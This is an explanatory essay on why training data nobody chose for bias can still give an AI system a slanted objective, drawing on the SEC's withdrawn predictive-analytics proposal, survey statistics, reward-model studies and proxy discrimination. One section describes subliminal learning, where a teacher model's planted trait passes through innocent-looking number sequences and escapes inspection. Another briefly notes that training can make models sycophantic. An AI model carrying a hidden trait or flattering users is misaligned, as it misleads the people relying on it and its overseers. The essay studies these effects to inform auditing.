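# Why training data that nobody chose for bias can still produce a biased objective

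## The assumption that unchosen data are safe

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples, called training data, so no programmer has to write the rule. Lenders use such programs to decide who gets credit, brokers use them to choose which investments a customer sees first, and every current chatbot is one. A firm that uses such a program to serve its customers usually gains more from some answers than from others, so customers and regulators have reason to ask whether the program favors the firm. A common reply is that nobody chose the training data with the firm in mind. If the data are, say, most of the public internet, it is hard to see how they could reflect the firm's interests.

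In August 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, considered building that reply into its rules. *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) proposed new duties for firms whose predictive technology might put the firm's interest ahead of the customer's. It also discussed six alternatives, including an exemption for technologies that draw on large datasets where the firm has "no reason to believe the dataset favors the interests of the firm", such as a chatbot trained on large portions of the internet. The SEC reasoned, in a single sentence, that if no bias went into choosing or creating the dataset, a firm could reasonably believe that "it does not consider the interest of the ...", though this might be hard to prove under the main rules.

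In the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, recalled that his mother used to dress his identical twin in red and him in green, and supposed that he might now respond less well to a green prompt on a screen. A brokerage app could learn this from training data that record past prompts and what users did next. Each recorded fact that the program can use to make a prediction, such as the colour of the prompt or the time of day, is an input variable. The target is the recorded quantity that the program learns to predict or to raise, which here might be whether the user placed a trade or how the user's savings stood a year later. For a chatbot, the target is at first the next word of a text and later, usually, the approval of people who rate its answers. The objective is what the trained system in effect pursues,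 and it depends on the target, the data and what the program happened to learn from them. Gensler was asking about the objective when he asked whether the app would avoid green "because it'll be good for my investment decisions" or because it would raise the firm's revenue, which he could not tell by looking at the prompt.

Such a system may involve two companies, a maker that trained the underlying model and a deployer that offers the system to customers or uses it to make decisions about them. A large AI company can be both, but a brokerage that licenses a chatbot is only the deployer and may never have seen the training data. Data are unchosen if nobody selected or created them to favour anyone. A slant is a systematic difference in a system's outputs that benefits one party and that the merits of the case do not explain.

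### What the SEC wanted firms to do

The proposal covered any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process" that predicts or steers investment behaviour, if the firm used it in dealing with investors. This included large language models and spreadsheets that used past market correlations to suggest how a customer should divide up her savings, but not chatbots that only reset passwords. A conflict of interest existed if the technology gave any weight to the firm's interests. The SEC defended this breadth by arguing that one factor favouring the firm, among thousands, might or might not change the result, and that the effect might not be apparent without testing.

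A firm would then have had to evaluate each technology for conflicts, including by testing it before first use, before any material change and periodically after that. For each conflict it found, it would have had to determine whether the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. In the SEC's example, a robo-adviser, an automated investment service, steers customers into the firm's own funds although cheaper or more suitable ones are available. The firm could eliminate the conflict by removing the data that identified its own funds. Or it could keep the data and give more weight to cost and risk-adjusted returns until the program no longer put the firm's interest first. Telling customers about the conflict would not have been enough, because the SEC thought these systems were too complex and too fast for a warning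 to help much. Firms would also have been responsible for conflicts that they reasonably should have found. They were to use reasonable care in looking for conflicts "rather than assuming" that there were none.

Examining a spreadsheet mostly means reading its formulas. Examining a large language model is much harder, as the SEC admitted. A firm might struggle to understand the training data if the model had learned from the entire internet, and a firm that licensed its model might have no access to the source code. Firms using "black box" algorithms, where nobody can say which inputs the program relied on or how it weighted them, would probably fail to meet the requirements as things stood. The SEC suggested building in features that explain the model's outputs, or restricting who could use the model and for what. It did not show that either would work on a model trained on the internet,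 and it asked the industry whether it had understood the explanatory features correctly.

Then there was the price. For evaluating technology, determining which conflicts mattered and dealing with those, the SEC estimated these costs:

| | Firm with simple technology | Firm with complex technology |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time at the outset | 25 hours | 350 hours |
| Cost at the outset | $11,150 | $156,100 |
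| Cost in each later year | $5,575 | $78,050 |
| Number of firms | 16,182 | 1,798 |
| Cost at the outset, all firms | about $180 million | about $281 million |

The figures are less reliable than they look. The number of complex firms is almost exactly a tenth of all the firms covered, which suggests it was assumed rather than counted, and a note to the estimates gives a different number of simple firms (17,719) that does not fit the totals. Still, the rough proportion is plausible. An opaque model costs far more to check than a transparent one, because somebody has to run it many times, record what investors and the firm each get out of it, and compare that with what other versions of the model would have given them. Written policies, descriptions and records would have added a further $43,417 per firm per year, or about $780 million across the industry.

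Money was perhaps the lesser problem. The SEC conceded that some technologies might have no conflict while the firm had "no practical or financially viable way to demonstrate" it. The firm would then give up a harmless tool, and its customers would lose the tool's benefits. That is the best case for the exemption. A chatbot trained on the internet looks like the sort of system that has no conflict but that a firm can't show to be free of one, and a rule that in practice bans such systems doesn't protect anyone.

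### Why the SEC hesitated

The SEC raised two objections to the exemption. First, it would lower the standard, because firms would only have to "reasonably believe" that their technology had no conflict, whereas the main proposal would have required them to test for one. The SEC acknowledged that a firm would probably need to do some checking to form a reasonable belief, and to repeat it regularly, but that belief would still be less than a test result. Second, a firm that could keep its exemption only while it had no reason to doubt its data would have a motive to avoid any test that might give it one.

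Elsewhere in the proposal, the SEC asked the public whether such an exemption should cover a technology trained on all the books in the English language, and how broad a dataset would have to be. It also asked whether firms should look into how the data were collected, and how to treat data that came in part from another predictive system, which might have brought its own conflicts. The SEC was not quite consistent about what the exemption would spare a firm. The heading of the passage mentions identification, evaluation and testing, while its opening sentence extends the exemption to all the proposed requirements.

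The SEC replied that firms ought to check, and that the exemption would discourage them from checking. It did not dispute the reasoning itself by arguing that a system trained on unchosen data might still favour the firm. One could accept both objections and still believe that the checks would nearly always find no problem.

Other passages of the same document give more reason for doubt. The SEC gave the example of a firm whose data contain outdated, higher costs for other companies' investment products and current, lower costs for the firm's own identical ones. The program will recommend the firm's products, although nobody designed it to. The SEC added in a footnote that the same sort of error could just as well favour a competitor's product, in which case the proposed rules would not have applied. The example therefore shows that an accident in the data can help the deployer, not that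 it tends to. In a passage on costs, the SEC also mentioned, without pursuing the point, that a technology may optimise for factors that merely correlate with the firm's interest.

### The industry's case and the withdrawal

The financial industry objected to the whole proposal, and much of its case has nothing to do with training data. Some of that case predates the proposal, because the SEC had asked for comments on digital practices in 2021. Robinhood, which runs a trading app, replied that conflicts of interest are not new in finance, and that existing law is based on the principle that investors can cope with them when firms disclose them adequately. The SEC counted Robinhood among the sceptical commenters, along with two trade bodies, the Investment Adviser Association and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association.

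They had a point about existing law. Investment advisers already owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which forbids them to put their own interests first, and since the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019, brokers have had a similar obligation whenever they make a recommendation to a retail customer. Gensler worried that this left a gap for prompts that fall short of a recommendation, such as a push notification or a flashing button. A critic could fairly ask why closing that gap required rules that covered an adviser's spreadsheet. The SEC considered limiting the rules to brokers' interactions that involve no recommendation. It noted that this would give up the benefits of testing everywhere else and subject prompts to more detailed rules than recommendations.

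The Insured Retirement Institute, another trade body, objected to what it called "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens". Emily Micale, the institute's director of federal regulatory affairs, asked in 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* for regulation that protects investors without "stifling access, innovation, or product choice". The SEC had already acknowledged much of this in its economic analysis. Firms might pass the costs on to their customers, replace an advice chatbot with human staff, or update their software less often because each material change would require more tests. Small firms would be most affected because they have fewer customers over whom to spread a fixed cost. These are serious objections to the rules as drafted, but they don't affect the exemption's reasoning, since someone can think the rules are far too broad and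 also think that unchosen data prove very little.

The rules never took effect. The SEC withdrew them, along with thirteen other proposals, effective June 17, 2025. Its notice of June 12, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), stated that the agency did not intend to issue final rules and would begin any future action with a new proposal, but gave no reason on the merits. The circumstances suggest that the withdrawal reflected a change of leadership and regulatory philosophy more than a verdict on this proposal. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers, Investment Companies and Broker-Dealers* (2025) connects it with the new chair Paul Atkins's June 3 testimony to Congress, in which he promised to consider how rules overlap and "how regulatory burdens build". Lawyers writing on freewritings.law (2025) described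 the predictive-technology rules as "extremely controversial", and according to Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* (2025), most observers had already doubted that the new commission would adopt any of the fourteen. The SEC therefore neither adopted nor finally rejected the large-dataset exemption.

### The argument in four steps

Although the rule is gone, any deployer of a licensed chatbot can still use the reasoning behind the SEC's sentence. The steps below reconstruct that reasoning so that it can be checked. The SEC did not set it out in steps, and a firm that relies on the idea might word it differently.

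1. Nobody chose the training data to favour the deployer.
2. Data gathered in that way do not favour the deployer.
3. A system trained on data that do not favour the deployer has an objective that does not favour the deployer.
4. The deployer may therefore believe, without testing, that its system does not favour it.

The argument moves from what people intended when they gathered the data to what the data are like, then to what the trained system pursues, and finally to what a firm is entitled to believe. The SEC's one-sentence version hides these changes of subject, partly through an ambiguous pronoun. A firm could reasonably believe that "it" does not consider the firm's interest, but "it" could mean the dataset or the technology. The first reading leaves out the technology, which is what customers deal with, while the second infers how a machine behaves from how people collected some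 text. Both readings need step 3, and the SEC offered no argument for it.

The exemption shifts in a similar way on what the firm has to know. Its heading requires only that the firm have no reason to believe that the data favour it, and a firm that has never looked meets that condition. The sentence under the heading refers to reasonably believing that the data do not favour the firm, which would ordinarily require some evidence. Steps 1 to 3 are supposed to supply that evidence, so that the firm can rely on the history of the data instead of inspecting the system.

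Some slants come from the kind of choice that step 1 rules out. In 2022 the SEC settled a case against Charles Schwab over robo-adviser portfolios that Schwab advertised as having no fee. The SEC alleged that the firm had set the share of cash in each portfolio in advance, because those levels guaranteed an affiliate a certain revenue. Anyone looking for a decision in the firm's favour would have found one. Under the four-step argument, every slant comes from such a decision, so there can be no slant where nobody made one.

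Steps 2 and 3 allow no exceptions, so the argument fails as a guarantee if unchosen data sometimes favour the deployer, or if a system can come to favour the deployer after learning from data that do not. This failure would not show that any particular system is slanted, and unchosen data could still make a slant less likely. Lending is a good place to test such reasoning. US lenders have for decades had to leave race and sex out of their decisions, and they have often used data that nobody gathered to disadvantage anyone. Researchers can compare the results with what borrowers paid and whether they defaulted.

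## What it means for training data to be neutral

Step 2 of the argument, that data gathered with no thought of the deployer do not favour the deployer, sounds almost like a tautology. Much of its appeal comes from the word "biased", which has two meanings. The SEC's sentence, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), concerns a dataset "not chosen or created in a biased manner". In ordinary English, this means that nobody favoured one side when putting the data together. In statistics, a way of collecting data is biased if it misses the truth in a consistent direction, whatever anybody wanted. A firm can often learn from the history of its data that nobody favoured one side, but little follows from this about what the data contain. Much more would follow if the data were unbiased in the statistical sense, which their history doesn't establish.

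### Four properties that go by one name

Calling a dataset neutral may mean that nobody intended it to favour anyone. In the 1980s, a British medical school wrote a program to sort its applicants and trained it on admission files from earlier years. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors apparently had before it. The selectors may have favoured some applicants, but the school presumably kept the files to record who got in, not to train a program.

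People may also call data neutral when they leave out every forbidden variable, such as race or sex. Suppose an employer wants a program to find good applicants and defines good employees as those who rarely arrive late. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that if people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live farther from work, traffic and bad trains will delay them more often. The program then ranks them lower, even if they do better at everything else and the data don't record their origin. Lateness has become a proxy, a variable that stands in for a missing one.

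Third, "neutral" can mean that the data represent the world accurately. A brokerage might have a complete and error-free log of what its customers do in its app. Customers who trade every day fill far more lines of the log than customers who bought a fund years ago and left it alone. A program trained on the log to predict what customers do next will learn that they usually trade, and the brokerage may well earn more when they do.

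Step 2 needs data that are independent, meaning statistically unrelated to anyone's interest, and none of these datasets qualifies. If the data were independent, knowing who would gain from a record wouldn't help you predict its contents or whether it was included. Hardly any data about people could be fully independent, because people write, buy and keep records for their own reasons. In practice, one can only ask whether a dataset is independent of a particular party's interest on a particular question. Xiao-Li Meng (2018) makes a similar point about data quality in general in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, arguing that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. A firm therefore can't certify its data as neutral once and then use them for everything.

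### The appeal to size

The SEC's exemption was for large datasets, and size does seem to help, since mistakes in opposite directions cancel when there are enough of them. How far this goes depends on the kind of mistake. Statisticians split the average squared error of an estimate into two parts:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Variance measures how much an estimate would vary if someone collected the same kind of data repeatedly. Bias is the gap between the average of those estimates and the truth. Suppose half of a population holds some opinion, and a survey's sampling method overstates that share by five percentage points. With 1,000 answers, the random error is about 1.6 points and the typical total error is 5.2. With 250,000 answers, the random error falls to 0.1 points, but the total error is still 5.0 because collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce the bias.

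Meng worked out exactly how large the error is when a dataset isn't a random sample. Take a population of N people and a quantity G, say 1 for everyone who supports a certain candidate and 0 for everyone else. Let R be 1 for each person whose answer is in the data and 0 for the rest. If n people are in the data, the recorded share is f = n/N. The average of G in the data then differs from its average in the population by

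error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and supporting the candidate. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to be recorded. The middle term shrinks as the share of people recorded grows, and reaches zero only when the data cover everyone. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of G, which grows as people differ more and is zero if they all agree, in which case one person's answer would be enough.

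The average in the data is the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. This covariance is the correlation of R and G multiplied by their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the middle term. Because this is only algebra, the result holds for every dataset, however it was produced, provided that the recorded answers are true.

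A properly drawn random sample keeps ρ tiny, at around 1/√N, whatever question is asked of the data. Nothing keeps ρ that small in data that people volunteer or that a firm happens to log. From a large survey of the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump, so Trump's voters were very slightly under-recorded. With that ρ, a survey of 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. It would miss by roughly two and a half percentage points, while the textbook margin of error would be less than a tenth of a point. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The problem also grows with population size. On average, the larger a state's electorate, the further Trump's actual share lay outside the survey's confidence interval.

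Meng allows that an undesigned process can be as good as a random sample if it amounts to one, as when people decide whether to answer by flipping a coin and their choice of coin has nothing to do with their answer. But knowing that nobody chose the data doesn't establish that it was selected by chance. A firm can't find the defect by studying the data more closely, because everyone in the data was included (R = 1), so the data alone can't show how inclusion varies with anything. Somebody has to compare the data with an outside source.

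### The vaccination surveys

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was such a source in 2021 for the number of American adults who had had a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, because it counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three online surveys with the CDC's figures.

| Survey | Answers | Where it found people | Error in May 2021 |
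|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | households with a known email address or phone number | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | a panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | 4.2 points |

Even if the CDC's count was off by 5 per cent, the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by at least 14 points. In April, a random sample of ten people would, on average, have given a more accurate estimate than the survey's 250,000 weekly answers. The small survey's organisers gave tablets to panel members without internet access, and its confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in ten out of eleven waves.

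Nothing suggests that the organisers of the large surveys wanted vaccine uptake to look high. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey under-represented them by nearly 20 percentage points even after weighting. This can't fully explain the overestimate, because the Household Pulse corrected for education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points. Correcting for the obvious differences between people in a dataset and those outside it may leave most of the error in place.

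*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India, where the average error was 37 points for a survey with about 25,000 answers and 14 points for one with 2,700.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) defends large surveys by arguing that Meng's framework leaves out sources of error other than biased sampling, and that a survey that gets the level wrong may still be good for following trends. The record on trends is mixed. The large surveys' errors grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 and 17 in May, so they also got the change in uptake wrong. But their ranking of the states by uptake agreed poorly with the CDC's in March and fairly well by May. This fits the point about purposes, since the same answers were bad for measuring uptake but tolerable for ranking states.

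Meng's identity applies to averages over a population, and a chatbot doesn't report averages. We need experiments to find out whether data that looks neutral can bias a chatbot.

### A political lean from statements of fact

In an early experiment of this sort, described in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, programs that score answers in place of human raters while a chatbot is being trained. They used four collections of true and false statements: encyclopaedia facts, school science, questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and 4,000 plain facts and falsehoods written by other language models. Little of this was political (about 2 per cent of one collection and under 1 per cent of the others), and they removed what they found. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs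 of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

Left-leaning statements got higher average scores in eleven of the twelve combinations of three model sizes and four datasets. Larger models usually leaned further left. The left lean was strong on labour unions and energy, but the models leaned right on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues suspected that false and right-leaning statements might share stylistic features, such as more negations, so they trained a simple model only on short runs of words. They found that style could explain the result for the machine-written facts but not for the other three datasets, and they left the cause open.

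Later work points to the language model on which a reward model is built. Developers usually make a reward model by further training a language model that has already learned from a huge body of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. For one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. One built on Llama, by the same developer and with the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings, and they also found it in the original language models. A firm that inspects only the data from the last stage of training is therefore inspecting too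 little data.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training texts of three openly documented models and used other language models to classify the documents. Only about one in twenty documents from the initial training stages was political. Among these, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. In the smaller collections used for later training, the ratio was at least 4.5 to one. The Pile had the highest ratio in the initial stage, 2.55. Fulay and colleagues used Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, so it is a plausible source of those models' lean, though neither group tested the link.

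Across eight policy issues, the stances in the texts correlated with the models' stances at 0.88. A correlation over eight issues suggests a cause but doesn't prove one. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues for a different explanation, that the aims developers train into chatbots, such as harmlessness, themselves coincide with left-leaning principles. This might account for finished chatbots, but Ceron and colleagues found the correlation in most models before any such training. Fulay and colleagues started from an older result that models lean right at first and move left only in later training. The two findings about early-stage models are hard to reconcile, and the question isn't settled.

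A political lean of this kind isn't necessarily a slant. On climate change, some left-leaning statements may score higher on merit because they are closer to the evidence. A broker also gains nothing from a model's views on labour unions. But the experiments do count against the general principle in step 2, because data that nobody selected for its politics still had a political lean.

### Traits that pass through numbers

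In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from training data in which no reader would notice it, and named the effect subliminal learning. In the design that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, researchers tell one language model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They make sure that the output never mentions the trait, and then train a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats too. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar effect in a much simpler system, where the teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student sees only random noise and learns to copy some extra outputs of the teacher that play no part in naming digits. It still recognises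 digits substantially better than chance, although it has never trained on a digit or a label.

According to Cloud and colleagues, the effect requires the teacher and student to start as the same model. Suppose both start with the same parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a little training has given the teacher its trait by shifting its parameters by Δ. The student is then trained to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, on any inputs. Let J be the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. A small training step of size η moves the student's parameters by about ηJJᵀΔ, and the overlap between this move and Δ is η‖JᵀΔ‖². This can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or sideways, but never away. Because the trait is part of Δ, the student can acquire it from data unrelated to the trait. If the two models start from different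 parameters, the gap between them also includes all their accidental differences, and this guarantee no longer holds.

Li and colleagues, who worked out the theory for small networks, call the shared start a strict prerequisite, but in language models it looks more like a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common. When both were the same small model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control model, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in their starting parameters and in the order of their training data, 19 per cent did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. In a variant where the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, same-model pairs had no consistent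 advantage.

Tang and colleagues also looked for what carried the trait. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers, keeping only how often the teacher began with each number. This preserved between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models and between 5 and 36 per cent in another. So at least part of the signal was that the teacher wrote some numbers more often than others.

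The effect has limits. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method worked in only one of four models tested, and failed for anything as complex as the belief that AI is superior to humans. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a liking for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not transfer at all. Some researchers attribute the whole effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the full model, but Tang and colleagues also obtained it with full training. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), the mechanism is still in dispute.

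Somebody had also planted the trait in the teacher, so these data were not unchosen in the ordinary sense. They matter for step 2 because they show that a dataset can pass any inspection of its contents and still depend on a preference. The SEC had asked how firms should treat data that came in part from another predictive system. If that system is closely related to the firm's own model, reading the data is not enough to show that they are neutral.

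### When interests cancel and when they don't

Even if all this is true, the strongest argument for the exemption is the breadth of the data. The internet contains marketing from thousands of firms, each promoting itself, along with complaints from their customers. One broker's pages are a tiny part of the whole, and its rivals' pages are biased in the other direction. So the data as a whole may be close to neutral even though no single text is.

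For errors that are independent and point in no common direction, the reply is correct. Let k sources each have an error that is zero on average and has variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two sources. The variance of their average is then

s²/k + (1 − 1/k) × r × s²

If r, the correlation between any two sources' errors, is 0, averaging a hundred sources cuts the typical error to a tenth of a single source's. If r is 0.2, averaging a hundred sources cuts it only to about 46 per cent, and adding more never brings it below about 45 per cent. If the errors also lean in one direction on average, that lean is a bias, and averaging does not reduce it.

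*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) provides some evidence that small biases in training data can cancel out in language models. Researchers took an ordinary collection of human preferences between answers and scored each item by how much an instruction to behave in a certain way, such as flattering the user, would strengthen a model's preference for the chosen answer. Training on the high-scoring items made several different models more sycophantic, while training on a random selection from the same collection had almost no such effect. The items' small biases nearly cancelled across the whole collection, but not among items selected for biases in the same direction. This selection was deliberate, but a filter that happened to correlate with the biases could in principle have the same effect.

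Shared errors are also common. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys of vaccination with a benchmark. In 29 of them, the error was too large to be chance, and 24 of those 29 gave estimates that were too high, so pooling the surveys would have left much of the error in place. Ceron and colleagues studied three models whose training texts did not overlap but still expressed very similar stances on the eight policy issues.

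Whether broad training data protects a broker's customers therefore depends on what they ask. If a customer asks which of two brokers is better, the brokers' interests are opposed and their texts may well offset each other. If she asks whether to trade this week or leave her savings alone, every broker that earns money from trading gains from the same answer, and adding more brokers' pages to the data only repeats the error. Plenty of other pages advise people to buy and hold, so one would have to measure which advice predominates in a given body of text.

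## What makes one variable a proxy for another

An employer who ranks applicants by how late they are likely to be can disadvantage people with an immigrant background without recording where anyone comes from. Statisticians call the mechanism omitted-variable bias. Suppose an outcome y depends on an included variable x and on a second variable, z, that is missing from the data:

y = βx + γz + error

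Suppose also that z rises by δ, on average, for each unit of x:

z = δx + error

Putting the second line into the first gives

y = (β + γδ)x + error

If the errors are unrelated to x, a program that fits a weight to x will give it the weight β + γδ instead of the true weight β. With β = 0, γ = 2 and δ = 0.5, x receives a weight of 1, even though x has no effect of its own on y.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from car insurance. Women tend to drive more safely than men, and a program with no better measure of careful driving may use something correlated with being a woman, such as part-time work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that women score two points higher than men for safety, that working hours have no effect on driving, and that women make up 80 per cent of part-timers and 30 per cent of full-timers. If the insurer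 removes sex from the data, part-timers still score one point higher than full-timers on average, so the program gives part-time work a one-point bonus. If there are as many part-timers as full-timers, the bonus puts women about half a point ahead of men on average, which restores about a quarter of the original gap.

The bonus is accurate as a prediction because part-timers in this example are safer drivers, but working part-time isn't what makes them safer. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore doesn't remove the bonus, and neither does cleaning the data, because the data contain no errors.

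### Deleting the obvious proxy

When the data contain many variables, the weight of each can gain a term of this kind. Together these gains add γ times the best guess at z that a weighted sum of the variables can produce to the model's output, so the better the variables jointly predict z, the more of its effect the model recovers. The share recovered is the square of the correlation between z and that best guess.

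Take a hundred weak signals, such as shopping habits and websites visited, each with a correlation of only 0.2 with z, and one strong signal, such as a postcode, with a correlation of 0.7. Call the part of each signal that has nothing to do with z its error. If the errors are unrelated to each other, the results are as follows:

| Variables in the data | Correlation of the best guess with z | Share of z's effect that returns |
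|---|---|---|
| One weak signal | 0.20 | 4% |
| The postcode alone | 0.70 | 49% |
| The postcode and 100 weak signals | 0.91 | 84% |
| 100 weak signals, postcode deleted | 0.90 | 81% |

Deleting the postcode hardly matters, because the weight on each weak signal grows by about a fifth, which makes up for most of the loss. The signals' independent errors cancel, as they do when many websites are pooled, but here what is left is the variable somebody wanted to exclude.

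The result depends on the assumption about errors. If the errors of the hundred weak signals correlate with each other at 0.2, deleting the postcode cuts the recovered share of z's effect from 54 per cent to the 17 per cent that the weak signals recover together. So deletion does help when the remaining variables mostly repeat one another.

Together, variables can also reveal what none of them reveals alone. Tschantz points out in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) that the language people speak at home is a much better guide to whether they are immigrants once you know which country they live in. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* (2025), Frank Fagan imagines a bank whose model predicts more defaults among divorced people. The bank is not allowed to refuse them loans for being divorced, but it knows which customers have changed their surname and how many joint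 accounts each customer holds.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, worked with German credit records in which everyone who was single and borrowed to buy a car was a man. Their invented applicant, Yahya, gets a good credit rating for reasons that include his being single and wanting a car. Gender isn't among the reasons, but in these records they apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien also prove that wherever the data contain a link like this, it is possible to write two programs that treat every real applicant identically even though only one of them uses gender, so removing gender from a program's inputs may not change any decision.

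Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable" whenever the law forbids the use of a trait that helps predict the outcome and no permitted variable captures the same information more directly. If a life insurer that may not use genetic tests also deletes family history, its program will pick up what it can of the missing information from viewing habits, spending or location data. They base their argument on how learning programs work and do not measure how much of a forbidden trait other variables recover. The calculation above suggests that they are right that some of it is recovered, but that the amount could be anything from slight to nearly complete.

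They also describe conditions under which the problem shrinks. An employer who needs tall workers but has no record of height may end up with a program that infers applicants' sex from the films they watch. Once the data include height, inferring sex no longer helps. Car insurers increasingly record how often a driver brakes suddenly, which measures care more directly than sex or its proxies do. Huntington's disease offers no such alternative measure, because a single gene determines who will develop it. Broad data can therefore make a program rely on a proxy less or more, depending on whether they include what matters to the outcome.

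### Rival definitions

A lender who wants to remove every proxy for race needs to know which variables are proxies, but *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition "far from obvious". Most definitions concern a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex that the law forbids using as a basis for decisions.

By the simplest definition, a proxy for an attribute such as race is any variable that correlates with it. Tschantz objects that a variable can correlate with race without being used in place of it. The gene variant behind sickle-cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups, so a test for the variant correlates with race, but a doctor who uses the test to predict the disease is not using it as a substitute for race. Whether a variable correlates with race also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a variable that is unrelated to race in the world as a whole, strongly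 related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. By the simplest definition, whether a hiring program that uses this variable is using a proxy for race would depend on where its customers are.

European Union law has a much stricter idea of a proxy. Weerts and colleagues explain that its courts treat a decision based on pregnancy as a decision based on sex, because the two are "inextricably linked". The employer's intent doesn't matter, and the law allows almost no justification. Few variables in a credit file are linked that closely to a protected characteristic.

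Prince and Schwarcz treat proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact, the legal term for unjustified harm that a facially neutral rule does to a protected group. A harmful rule qualifies only if it is useful to the firm at least partly because of its unequal effect. In their example, a life insurer's program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry genes that raise that risk, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black, because it would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

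Proxy discrimination can happen with or without intent. When American banks and insurers could no longer turn customers away for their race, many refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods instead, a practice known as redlining. The law treats such intentional proxy discrimination as disparate treatment, which covers both discrimination by intent and the explicit use of a protected attribute. The life insurer with the Facebook data may only want accurate prices. It may not know that its program uses the group, or it may know this but not know why the group predicts claims. Prince and Schwarcz call this unintentional proxy discrimination and class it as a kind of disparate impact.

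To test whether a variable meets their definition of a proxy, one can add the missing attribute to the model and see whether the variable loses weight, as x would in the formula above. Tschantz shows that this test can mislead. If two variables contain exactly the same information, ridge regression, a common method, gives each of them half the weight, so each looks like a proxy for the other. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which is the proxy.

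Causal definitions are meant to include that knowledge. Kilbertus et al., discussed by both Tschantz and Weerts et al., count a variable as a proxy only if the protected attribute helps cause it. Suppose that education makes people less religious and also changes their vocabulary. Vocabulary then correlates with religion, but religion doesn't cause it, so under this definition a hiring program that scores vocabulary isn't using a proxy for religion. Tschantz finds this too narrow. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical bills could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. The bills and the willingness both depend on health and neither causes the other, yet the employer can use the answers to screen out workers likely to have high bills, as one would expect of a proxy.

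Causal definitions have a deeper difficulty with race, because showing that race affects where someone lives requires separating race from the social circumstances that come with it. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that this is hard if those circumstances are part of what race is, and they offer a framework meant to get around the problem.

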